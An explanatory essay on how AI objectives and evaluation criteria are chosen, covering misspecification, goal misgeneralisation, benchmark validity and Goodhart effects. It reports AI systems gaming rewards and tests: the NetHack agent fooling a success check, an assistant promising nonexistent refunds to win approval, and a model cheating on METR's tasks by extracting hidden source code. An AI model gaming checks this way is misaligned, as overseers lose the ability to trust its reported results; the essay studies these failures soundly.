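# Evaluating AI objectives: how criteria are chosen and whether layers of evaluation catch a wrong goal

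## What does it mean to evaluate an AI system's objective?

Developers of modern AI systems usually choose a quantity that stands for success rather than writing out the system's behaviour rule by rule. A training procedure then repeatedly adjusts the system to raise that quantity, or to lower it if it measures error, and the developers test the result. Evaluating an AI system's objective means asking whether the chosen quantity was a good stand-in for what people wanted, and whether the finished system works towards that quantity. The two answers can differ, and engineers who confuse the questions may try to fix the wrong problem.

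Many of the clearest cases come from reinforcement learning, where a system (an "agent") tries out actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning research, gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. A programmer can write that rule down, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, so developers of chatbots often train a reward model instead. People or other AI systems rank outputs from best to worst, the reward model learns to predict those rankings as a score, and the score serves as the reward for training another model.

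Reward hacking occurs when a system finds an effective but unintended way to collect reward. In one anecdote in the collection, Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI trained a GPT text generator too heavily against a reward model for positive sentiment. The generator then steered every story the researchers began towards a wedding party. At least once, it cut the story off with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano guessed that a weak predictor of sentiment assigns higher confidence to weddings than to other happy events, so a wedding is the highest-scoring continuation of any story.

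### Three goals and the gaps between them

Suppose a telephone company puts an AI assistant on its customer line. The managers want it to solve callers' problems quickly. This is the intended goal, which is what the people responsible for a system want it to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The engineers need a number to train on, and the call records contain durations, so they reward short calls. That reward is the specified objective, which is the reward, loss or written specification that drives training. The learned goal is whatever the trained assistant's behaviour tends to bring about. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, call nearly the same three things the ideal, design and revealed specification.

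The specified objective can fail to match the intended goal. Suppose the reward for each call is ten points minus one for every minute. The assistant gets nine points for cutting a caller off after one minute and two points for getting a bill corrected in eight. The managers would rank those calls the other way round, so the objective is misspecified, meaning it orders some outcomes differently from the intended goal in ways that matter.

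Suppose the engineers then correct the reward so that a solved problem earns ten points, an unsolved one earns nothing, and time spent subtracts only a little. All the calls in the training set happen to be about forgotten passwords, so the system can solve every one by sending a reset link and saying goodbye. Once the line opens, people with billing disputes also call, and the system sends them a reset link and says goodbye too. The corrected reward would give those calls no points, but it was never applied to one because training included no such calls. The fault here is a mismatch between the specified objective and the learned goal.

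Callers only notice the gap between the intended goal and the learned goal. The other two gaps can cancel, so this gap is not necessarily their sum. For example, engineers might use the crude short-call reward to train an assistant that cannot hang up, with simulated callers who keep talking until they have an answer. The quickest way to end such a call is to solve the problem, so the assistant learns to solve problems. It behaves well despite its bad objective, which nobody discovers until the engineers add a function for ending calls and resume training.

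### One bad call, two possible causes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these faults goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. In its example of misgeneralisation, an agent was correctly rewarded for collecting a coin, but the coin always sat in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that pursued the wrong goal even though the information it needed to act correctly was available during the test. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know beforehand, and it trained alongside a bot that did know the order. It learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the bot with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, receiving negative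 reward that it could observe at every step. It was still competent, since it could find its way through a landscape full of obstacles. When the researchers instead turned its visual input upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which is a failure of competence. Following the anti-expert led to a worse score than getting stuck, because an agent that does nothing usually ends near zero, while the one following the anti-expert ended well below.

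Language models can fail this way without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with exactly two unknown quantities, in which the model first asks the user for the missing values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher responded "What's 6?" Asking a question before answering had fitted every example. Shah and colleagues define a model's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, which doesn't imply that the model has desires. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, so a test can only rule out goals that would have led to different behaviour in that test.

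Researchers therefore look for situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behavior. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a simulated mouse that is rewarded for reaching cheese. When the cheese is in the corner of the maze, going to the cheese and going to the corner are the same behavior. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the researchers scored the mouse twice, once with the true reward and once with a substitute reward for reaching the corner. A low true score with a high substitute score suggests a capable mouse with the wrong goal, while two low scores would suggest that the mouse couldn't handle the maze. The telephone company could likewise score its billing calls twice, once for solved disputes and once for reset links sent.

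The distinction matters because the two faults need different fixes. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step tests long after the monsters had gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200. More varied training fixed the fault without a change to the reward. With more varied training, an assistant rewarded for short calls would learn to cut off a wider range of customers, because its reward would still be wrong.

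When the reward is a formula, engineers can identify the fault by running the formula on the bad call. A high score means that the objective was misspecified, and a low score means that the assistant learned a sound objective wrongly. The fault is harder to identify when the reward comes from human judgement. Suppose that supervisors read transcripts and approve the good ones, without making a mistake during training. In use, the assistant starts telling callers that a refund is on its way when none is, and the transcripts read so well that a supervisor would approve them. If the specified objective was "solve the problem", the assistant learned it wrongly, but if it was "get the supervisor's approval", the assistant learned it perfectly and the objective was misspecified. Both readings fit every training call, so the training records cannot show which is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting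 Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal result for this situation, showing that an agent trained on the feedback of a fallible evaluator may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur in the same system. When a case is mixed or ambiguous, it is probably more useful to ask what the supervisors could not see and which kinds of call were missing from training than to label the fault.

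### The objective satisfaction assumption

People in the field often talk as though the gap between specified objective and learned goal did not exist, as though a system trained to maximise some reward were a system that maximises it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption and trace it as far as the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In its exact form the assumption is that the trained model has the lowest loss that any function whatever could achieve, over all the situations the system will meet in use. (Loss is the quantity that training drives down; a reward with its sign reversed will do.) Writing *L* for that real-world loss, they split the shortfall into parts with a decomposition from statistical learning theory:

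*L*(trained model) − *L*(best possible function) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a network of a given size and design can represent only some functions, and the best one may not be among them. Estimation error comes from training on a finite and often skewed sample of the world. Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm stops, often on purpose, before it has found the best settings for that sample. The total of the three cannot fall below zero, and in any realistic system it will be above zero. Maier and colleagues go slightly too far when they hold that none of the individual terms can fall below zero either, so that a single non-zero term refutes the assumption. A model stopped early can have a lower real-world loss than one that fits the sample perfectly, which is a good reason to stop early and makes the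 optimisation term negative.

Of these errors, estimation error best explains the password assistant. Maier and colleagues single it out because it changes the objective itself. The assistant was trained to solve the problems in a sample, and far more policies do well at that than at solving callers' problems in general. A reward model is also a trained model, so it has all the same errors, and the specified objective may already be inaccurate before the main training starts.

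How much follows from this is open to dispute. Strictly speaking, the assumption also fails for an image classifier that mislabels one photograph in ten thousand, and few people would worry about that. Maier and colleagues argue that developers need a principled limit on optimisation, since a small gap between proxy and goal may widen disastrously under enough optimisation. Their mathematics covers particular families of probability distributions, and they concede that nobody can tell in advance which case a real system falls under. The modest part of their argument is still hard to reject, because someone who has read the telephone company's reward formula and found it flawless does not yet know how the assistant will handle a billing dispute.

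### The test is a proxy too

So somebody has to look at behaviour, using an evaluation criterion, which is a rule that sets what to observe, how to score it and what score passes. The telephone company might compute the average length of 500 recorded calls and pass any assistant that averages under four minutes. Like the reward, that criterion is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can measure directly. Here both use the same proxy, call length, so an assistant that hangs up on people will easily pass.

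The overlap can be harder to spot. If the company switches to a satisfaction survey that plays at the end of the call, callers whom the assistant has cut off never hear it. Rudner and Toner describe a résumé-screening tool at Amazon that learned from the résumés of people the company had hired and began to mark down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Engineers noticed after several months. Testing the tool on other past hiring decisions would not have revealed the problem, because the tool's fault was that it agreed with such decisions. Using human graders does not necessarily avoid the problem either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the systems more accurate. If the same evaluators had graded a final test, they would have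 wrongly recorded an improvement in accuracy.

Dharna and colleagues describe a faulty success check in the computer game NetHack. In one standard task, an agent must fight its way down a dungeon to a character called the Oracle, somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. Earlier methods had often failed to get there. Klissarov and colleagues, who had built a reward model from a language model's judgments of progress in NetHack, were surprised to find that their agent succeeded in 40% of attempts. But the agent was staying on the first level, where it hunted down a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which causes hallucinations in the game. During a hallucination, every monster on the screen changes its appearance at each step, and eventually one next to the agent would look like the Oracle. The software checked for an Oracle symbol beside the agent, found one and reported success.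 Both the agent's reward for the task and the researchers' success rate relied on that check, so fooling it raised both. The researchers discovered the trick by reading the records of play, which did not depend on the check.

Organisations can make this mistake without training a model. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had moved much of its customer service to AI. In May 2025, according to Fortune (2025), its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that this had lowered quality. He was talking about how managers had organised the service, and they could have given cost too much weight whether or not it was part of any model's reward.

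### When the checks can happen

Developers can evaluate at several points, and each kind of check in the series is an evaluation layer. In the earliest layer, developers check the reward alone, before any training. An engineer at the telephone company can write down two imaginary calls, one cut off and one patiently resolved, and see which earns more reward. Ten minutes of this would expose the flaw in the short-call reward but turn up no problem with the corrected reward, since it has no flaw to find.

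During training, engineers can read samples of calls as the average reward rises and check how the assistant is earning it. Once the model is finished, the company can run it on a fixed set of test calls, have testers play awkward customers, or let investigators look freely for anything odd. These checks will catch the password habit if somebody thinks to include a billing dispute. In limited use, the company routes perhaps one real caller in a hundred to the assistant, and nobody has to anticipate the disputes because real callers will raise them on the first morning. The company still needs a criterion that registers them, such as the number of people who ring back within the week, because average call length will look excellent.

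Rudner and Toner worry most about misspecifications that stay hidden in testing and emerge only over long periods or at large scale. Their example is a recommendation system that maximises engagement and ends up feeding extremist material to the minority of users who find it engaging. The telephone company's equivalent would be customers who never complain or ring back, but leave when their contracts run out, a year after the trial ended.

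## How are evaluation criteria chosen?

The telephone company would judge the same assistant very differently by timing calls than by counting repeat calls, so someone has to choose what to measure. In making that choice, the large AI developers draw on written descriptions of how a model should behave, scenarios of serious harm, earlier failures, users' ratings, the law, and the cost of scoring. Criteria drawn from each of these sources tend to miss a particular kind of flaw.

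### Where criteria come from

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, covering topics such as conflicting instructions, risky situations, honesty and tone. According to *SpecEval* (2025), Anthropic tries to instil traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness in its Claude models by training them against a "constitution" of principles. Evaluators can turn a written rule into a test by devising prompts that a model following the rule would answer differently from one breaking it. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe released a suite that measures how well models follow the Model Spec.

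Such a suite measures how well a model follows the document, so any mistake in the document also appears in the tests. A specification also has no rule for cases its writers did not foresee. Guo and Wolfe call the Model Spec a living document that changes as such cases turn up. OpenAI has also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, though it concedes that these do not yet reflect broad perspectives. Outsiders can prompt a model and watch what it does, but *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns that they may find the results hard to interpret and that developers may not follow the procedures they meant to follow.

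Evaluators build a threat model by starting from a harm and working out what a system would need to cause it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max against two such harms, a model automating AI research and a model copying itself and running outside anyone's control. METR estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 42 minutes, and concluded that it was a low-risk step on both counts. Threat models cover only the harms people have imagined. They usually start from catastrophes, so they are little help in evaluating an assistant that flatters its callers or promises refunds that do not exist.

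Other, more ordinary criteria come from past failures. After its first week, the telephone company would add a billing dispute to its test calls, and OpenAI has said it plans to keep adding cases from real use to the difficult prompts it uses to test models against the Model Spec. Developers write this kind of test only after a failure has happened, and it covers the particular form that failure took. Engineers who train the system on the billing disputes they have on file may fix those without improving how it handles unfamiliar complaints.

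User ratings are appealing because they do not depend on anyone's foresight. But a thumbs-up records only that a user liked a reply at that moment. Users cannot mark down errors they do not notice, they have no reason to report harm to someone outside the conversation, and many like being agreed with. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reports that sycophancy varies with the preference data used to train a model. OpenAI suspected that thumbs-up data helped make a 2025 update to GPT-4o sycophantic.

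The law adds criteria that developers might not have chosen. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", a status that usually depends on how much computation went into training. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) summarises the accompanying Code of Practice as requiring these developers to identify and assess severe, Union-wide risks, mitigate them, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. These requirements do not cover faults too small or too scattered to count as a Union-wide threat.

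Legal texts also tend to name a property without setting a pass mark. The *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translated the Act's requirements into existing and new tests. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* points out that the scores are relative and have no threshold for compliance. For one requirement, the suitability of training data, the researchers had a test but could not run it because they had no access to any model's training data.

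Cost also affects which criteria are chosen. Most published tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and a computer can score one almost for free if every task has one short correct answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, where an answer counts only if it is identical to the stored one. Such scoring leaves out whatever lacks a short correct answer, including most of what the telephone company's customers care about. People also keep using an automatic scorer once it exists. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of Perspective, an automated toxicity scorer that became the accepted standard for judging hateful language in model outputs despite known biases.

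### What 194,955 questions covered

Prandi and colleagues tried to measure how far common benchmarks cover the 13 capabilities (what a model can do) and 9 propensities (what it tends to do) listed in the Code of Practice. They picked out commonly used benchmarks from the public documentation of five large developers and kept those with some bearing on the Code, leaving out pure coding and mathematics. They also added a newer test, Humanity's Last Exam. The resulting six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tested. On a sample of 597 questions that experts had labelled by hand, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

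On average, a benchmark devoted 61.6% of its relevant questions to the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact). The benchmarks had no questions about three capabilities: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research.

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) overstates this result as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus", when the corpus was six benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues also assigned 844 questions, or 0.4% of the total, to the wider risk of losing control of an AI system. These questions make little difference in practice, because 813 of them are labelled "misalignment with human intent" and mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

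The hallucination figure is also less reliable than it looks. Most of the questions behind that label come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where the labelling treated any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. But a model can choose a wrong answer without making anything up. The study also covers only public benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers commission specialised and often confidential evaluations as well, and METR's work on the automation of AI research addresses one of the three empty categories. Still, the study shows that a developer could report nearly 200,000 test questions to a regulator while providing almost no information about the risks the regulator ranks highest.

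### From a concept to a score

Counting questions by topic assumes that each question tests the topic it is labeled with. Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the result. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match.

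Evaluators need to define what they are measuring before they choose a task. Branford and Kraft, drawing on earlier work by Wallach and colleagues, distinguish between a background concept, the bundle of things that different people mean by a word, and a systematised concept, the one meaning an evaluator settles on for a purpose. In ordinary speech, for example, sycophancy covers flattery, giving in under pressure and praise for bad work, and people disagree about whether it includes mere politeness. Ulurmak and Kurban define it as agreement with a user's premises or preferences despite contrary evidence. This definition is much more precise, but it excludes praise for a dull poem unless there is evidence that the poem is dull.

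Suppose an evaluator now writes 200 factual questions with known answers. The model gets each question twice, once plainly and once with a remark from the user suggesting a particular wrong answer. It answers 160 of the plain questions correctly, but switches to the user's wrong answer on 24 of those when the remark is added. The switch rate is 24 out of 160, or 15%. Dividing by all 200 would give 12%, but would make a model that knows less look better, because it has fewer right answers to switch from. Models also vary from one run to the next, so the evaluator should ask the plain questions again. If the model switches to the same wrong answer on four questions without any remark, the remark caused only about 20 of the 24 switches, and the rate falls to 12.5%.

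This supports only the narrow claim that, when a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question in a single exchange, the model gives up a correct answer about one time in eight. The test doesn't measure how the model responds to business plans, or to a user who becomes upset during a long conversation. A second test is also needed to check whether the model accepts valid corrections, because a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on this one. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI is similarly strict about claims in general. For example, an evaluator has to hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed to claim that one system outperforms another.

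Few benchmark builders go through all these steps. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, and narrowed them to 445 through a keyword search, automated screening and review by 29 experts. Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a difference was real or due to chance.

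Of the articles, 53.4% presented evidence for the validity of their benchmark. This count is generous because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The remaining benchmarks may still be valid, but their articles presented no evidence of it. The percentages are also approximate, since two reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, with an average of 0.524 on a chance-corrected scale.

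A benchmark can be flawed even when its questions come from a respected source. One example from the review is that some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on them is therefore a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers, which language models struggle with.

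### Do tests with the same name agree?

If two tests measure the same thing, they should rank a group of models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026) by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities such as reasoning and 39 for safety concepts such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. They excluded four benchmarks on which the leading models barely differed from the middling ones and four on which answer formatting had distorted the scores. For each pair of the remaining 48, they computed a rank correlation, which is 1 when the two benchmarks order the models identically, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed.

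Scores on capability benchmarks were mostly correlated, about as strongly between benchmarks with different labels as between those with the same label, so a "knowledge" test and a "reasoning" test may measure much the same ability. But among safety benchmarks for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, many pairs with the same label had correlations near or below zero. Two competing developers could therefore each truthfully report the better result on bias by choosing different benchmarks.

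Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did. In their regression, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they separated benchmarks that use a language model as judge from all the others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of the concept disappeared.

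BBQ is a widely used test of social bias, but its most commonly reported score, accuracy, may measure something else. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and models' accuracy on BBQ tracks their results on reasoning tests more closely than their results on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases. BBQ also supplied 96.4% of the bias questions in the EU mapping, so the apparently good coverage of bias there depends heavily on this one test.

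Weak agreement does not prove that the benchmarks are bad, because safety concepts may have several parts that need not go together, as Desai and colleagues point out. Their study also left out tests that need human graders or more than one turn of conversation. In one case the disagreement was deliberate. Models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on over-refusal tests, which check whether a model also refuses harmless ones. Researchers built these tests because a model that refuses everything would do very well on tests of refusing harmful requests.

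### Faulty tests and undecided rules

Even a well-chosen task can have a flawed metric. In SWE-bench, a model must repair real bugs in open-source software, and its repair counts as correct if it passes tests that the original programmers wrote for their own fix. Many of those tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. Its scores became standard in model releases, and OpenAI used them to help track dangerous capabilities. Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

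OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model could not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, as when a programmer had fixed three bugs at once but the description included only one.

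The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems, so it covers 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or about 16%. If a model could not pass any of those legitimately, its score would top out near 84%. Above that ceiling, a model gets ahead mainly by having seen the answers, and the leaders were already at 80.9%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks its engineers considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning drew on release notes that described the change it had to make.

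The audit started from failures, so it was suited to finding tests that reject good work. Tests that accept bad work would mostly be among the problems o3 had solved, which nobody checked. Such tests were found in the replacement benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had recommended it but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the problem human reviewers identified most often was tests too thin to catch an incomplete fix. Accepting bad work is the worse fault in a safety criterion, because people usually investigate a failure but seldom investigate a pass. Caban cites an extreme case from another benchmark, in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

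Even when the tests work, evaluators sometimes have to decide what counts as success. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon three ways.

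| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The largest estimate for the same model on the same tasks is at least 24 times the smallest. One reason is that few tasks are long enough to measure such a strong model precisely. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The choice of rule also changes the model's ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under the standard rule, but far ahead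 of both under the most lenient one.

The right rule for scoring cheats depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Someone who wants to hire the model to write software should count a cheat as a failure, because the model did not do the work as requested. Someone worried about what the model could do if it tried has less reason to count it as a failure, since a model that takes a shortcut may have been able to solve the task properly. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

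### Pass marks, weights and vetoes

Once a criterion has a trustworthy score, somebody still has to set the pass mark. Suppose the telephone company will accept an assistant only if it invents no refunds in 100 test calls. An assistant that invents a refund in 1% of calls will pass with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. This is the test's miss rate for such assistants, the share of flawed systems that it passes. With 300 calls, the miss rate drops to about 5%. But the longer test also has about a 26% chance of rejecting an assistant that invents a refund in only 0.1% of calls, which the managers may think good enough. To reduce both errors at once, the company needs an even larger sample and a pass mark between 0.1% and 1%.

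A company that adds several scores together has to decide how much weight to give each one. Say that solved problems make up 50% of the total, politeness 30% and honesty 20%, and that an assistant needs 85 points out of 100. An assistant that scores 95, 90 and 60 on the three gets 86.5 and passes despite its low honesty score. If the company also requires at least 80 on each criterion, the same assistant fails. Klarna's chief executive admitted to a badly chosen weight when he said that cost had counted for too much. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that reports on a model keep capability, robust behaviour and public disclosure separate instead of merging them into a single safety score. The example supports this, since the total hid a low score on one criterion.

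An evaluation is blocking if a model that scores below a set minimum can't be released, whatever its other results. Developers only track other evaluations, recording the score, comparing it with the previous model's and leaving people to interpret it. Blocking has the advantage of settling in advance what happens if the result is bad and the launch date is near, but it requires more reliable measurement. Caban proposes minimum levels of agreement between graders that rise with the stakes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the minimum is 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 where the score decides whether a system goes into use.

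This is reasonable, because a company can hardly cancel a launch over a grade that the next grader would have reversed. But high agreement isn't enough. Caban warns that graders who all see the same distorted picture will agree about it. The telephone company's supervisors, for example, could all approve transcripts that promise refunds that don't exist.

A strict reliability rule also has a drawback. Computers can score factual recall with perfect consistency, while graders disagree about honesty and sycophancy, so a developer that followed the rule mechanically would block releases over poor factual recall and only track the other two. To avoid this, the developer could hold a release after a bad score on an unreliable sycophancy test until someone has read the conversations and explained the score, even though a good score on the same test would prove little.

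Engineers also have the strongest reason to train models to pass the evaluations that can block a launch. If they do this by training on the test questions, the score will rise without much change in the behaviour it is meant to measure. Engineers are under less pressure to train for an evaluation that is tracked but cannot block a launch, so it may stay informative for longer, provided that someone with the authority to delay a release reads it.

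## Can a flawed objective be found before a system is trained on it?

The telephone company's short-call reward is a one-line formula, so comparing two imaginary calls is enough to reveal its flaw. A reward model is a neural network, often with billions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading it which outputs it overrates. Engineers can run it on sample outputs and check whether it ranks them correctly. But a reward can rank almost every ordinary output correctly and still ruin the system trained on it, because training makes unusual outputs common.

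### How training finds the flaw

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes a flawed reward as a mixture:

*r* = α*q* + (1 − α)*s*

Here *q* is the true quality of an output, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on quality. The spurious feature *s* is something that raters happened to reward although it does not make the output better. For the telephone assistant, *s* might be how confident a reply sounds.

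Let *q* and *s* both run from 0 to 1, and let α be 0.7. A reply with *q* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.2 scores 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. A reply with *q* = 0.6 and *s* = 1.0 scores 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72, so the worse reply scores higher.

Ordinary data can hide this flaw. With these weights, the reward misorders two replies only if their difference in *s* is more than 7/3 times their difference in quality. If all the replies the engineers collected sound about equally confident, with *s* between 0.2 and 0.4, the reward can only misorder pairs whose quality differs by less than about 0.09. It would make no mistakes on a test made of clearly good and clearly bad replies.

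Training then shifts the model towards whatever scores highest. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for chatbots, developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant λ times the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Gans shows that the best solution multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(*r*/λ), where *r* is the output's reward, and rescales the results to add up to one. A small λ therefore shifts the model strongly towards high-reward outputs.

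Suppose the starting model gives the good reply 999 times in 1,000 and the overconfident one once, and the overconfident reply's reward is 0.03 higher. At λ = 0.01, the overconfident reply makes up about 2% of the trained model's output. Its share rises to about 29% at λ = 0.005 and about 96% at λ = 0.003. An engineer who had read 300 replies from the starting model would probably not have seen an overconfident one.

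This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the mixture, the measure stays the same, but it was accurate only for the outputs that existed before anyone optimized for it.

Gans advises developers to leave the model general where possible and apply preferences afterwards, for instance by sampling several replies and keeping the one that a separate scorer rates highest. The developer can then replace a bad scorer without retraining the model. Until someone notices the problem, though, the scorer makes the same mistake. With the model in the example, the highest-rated reply would be the overconfident one about 1.6% of the time in samples of 16 replies, and about 63% of the time in samples of 1,000.

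### Attributes the objective leaves out

A reward can also be flawed because it leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. In its example, a recommendation system affects ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. The designers reward the system only for ad revenue and engagement quality.

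Suppose the attributes start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a utility of 18, and none can fall below zero. The system may first move to 5, 5, 5 and 5, which raises utility to 20, the highest possible. But the reward is only 10 there and can still rise. It peaks when the two rewarded attributes reach about 7.1 each and the other two have dropped to zero. Utility is then about 14.1, down from 18 at the start.

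Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever such a process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. Under further conditions, utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the designers chose and however the robot optimises. These are the assumptions:

- More of every attribute is always better, and every attribute uses up some of a shared resource.
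- The robot pushes its reward all the way to the limit.
- Moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set, for every level of utility.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage. With a floor at zero, as in the example, the loss is limited.

The assumption that all attributes compete is the easiest to doubt. An assistant that solves a caller's problem also satisfies the caller with no extra effort, so the telephone company can leave satisfaction out of the reward without losing much. Leaving out honesty is riskier, because a false promise is an easy way to end a call. The theorem is most useful to engineers as a reason to list what they have left out and ask which items the system could sacrifice for a higher score.

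Either of two changes to the model removes the bad result. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, so any gain in reward is a gain in utility, but someone then has to protect attributes that nobody has listed. In the second, the person replaces the reward at regular intervals as the world changes, so reward design continues through training and use.

### More optimisation, more damage

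Pan and colleagues showed experimentally in 2022 that the harm from a flawed reward can grow with optimisation. They trained agents on flawed rewards in four simulated environments, including traffic control and epidemic response, and varied the agents' capability, for example through network size and training length. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a certain level. A reward that works well in a trial with a small model may therefore fail with a large one.

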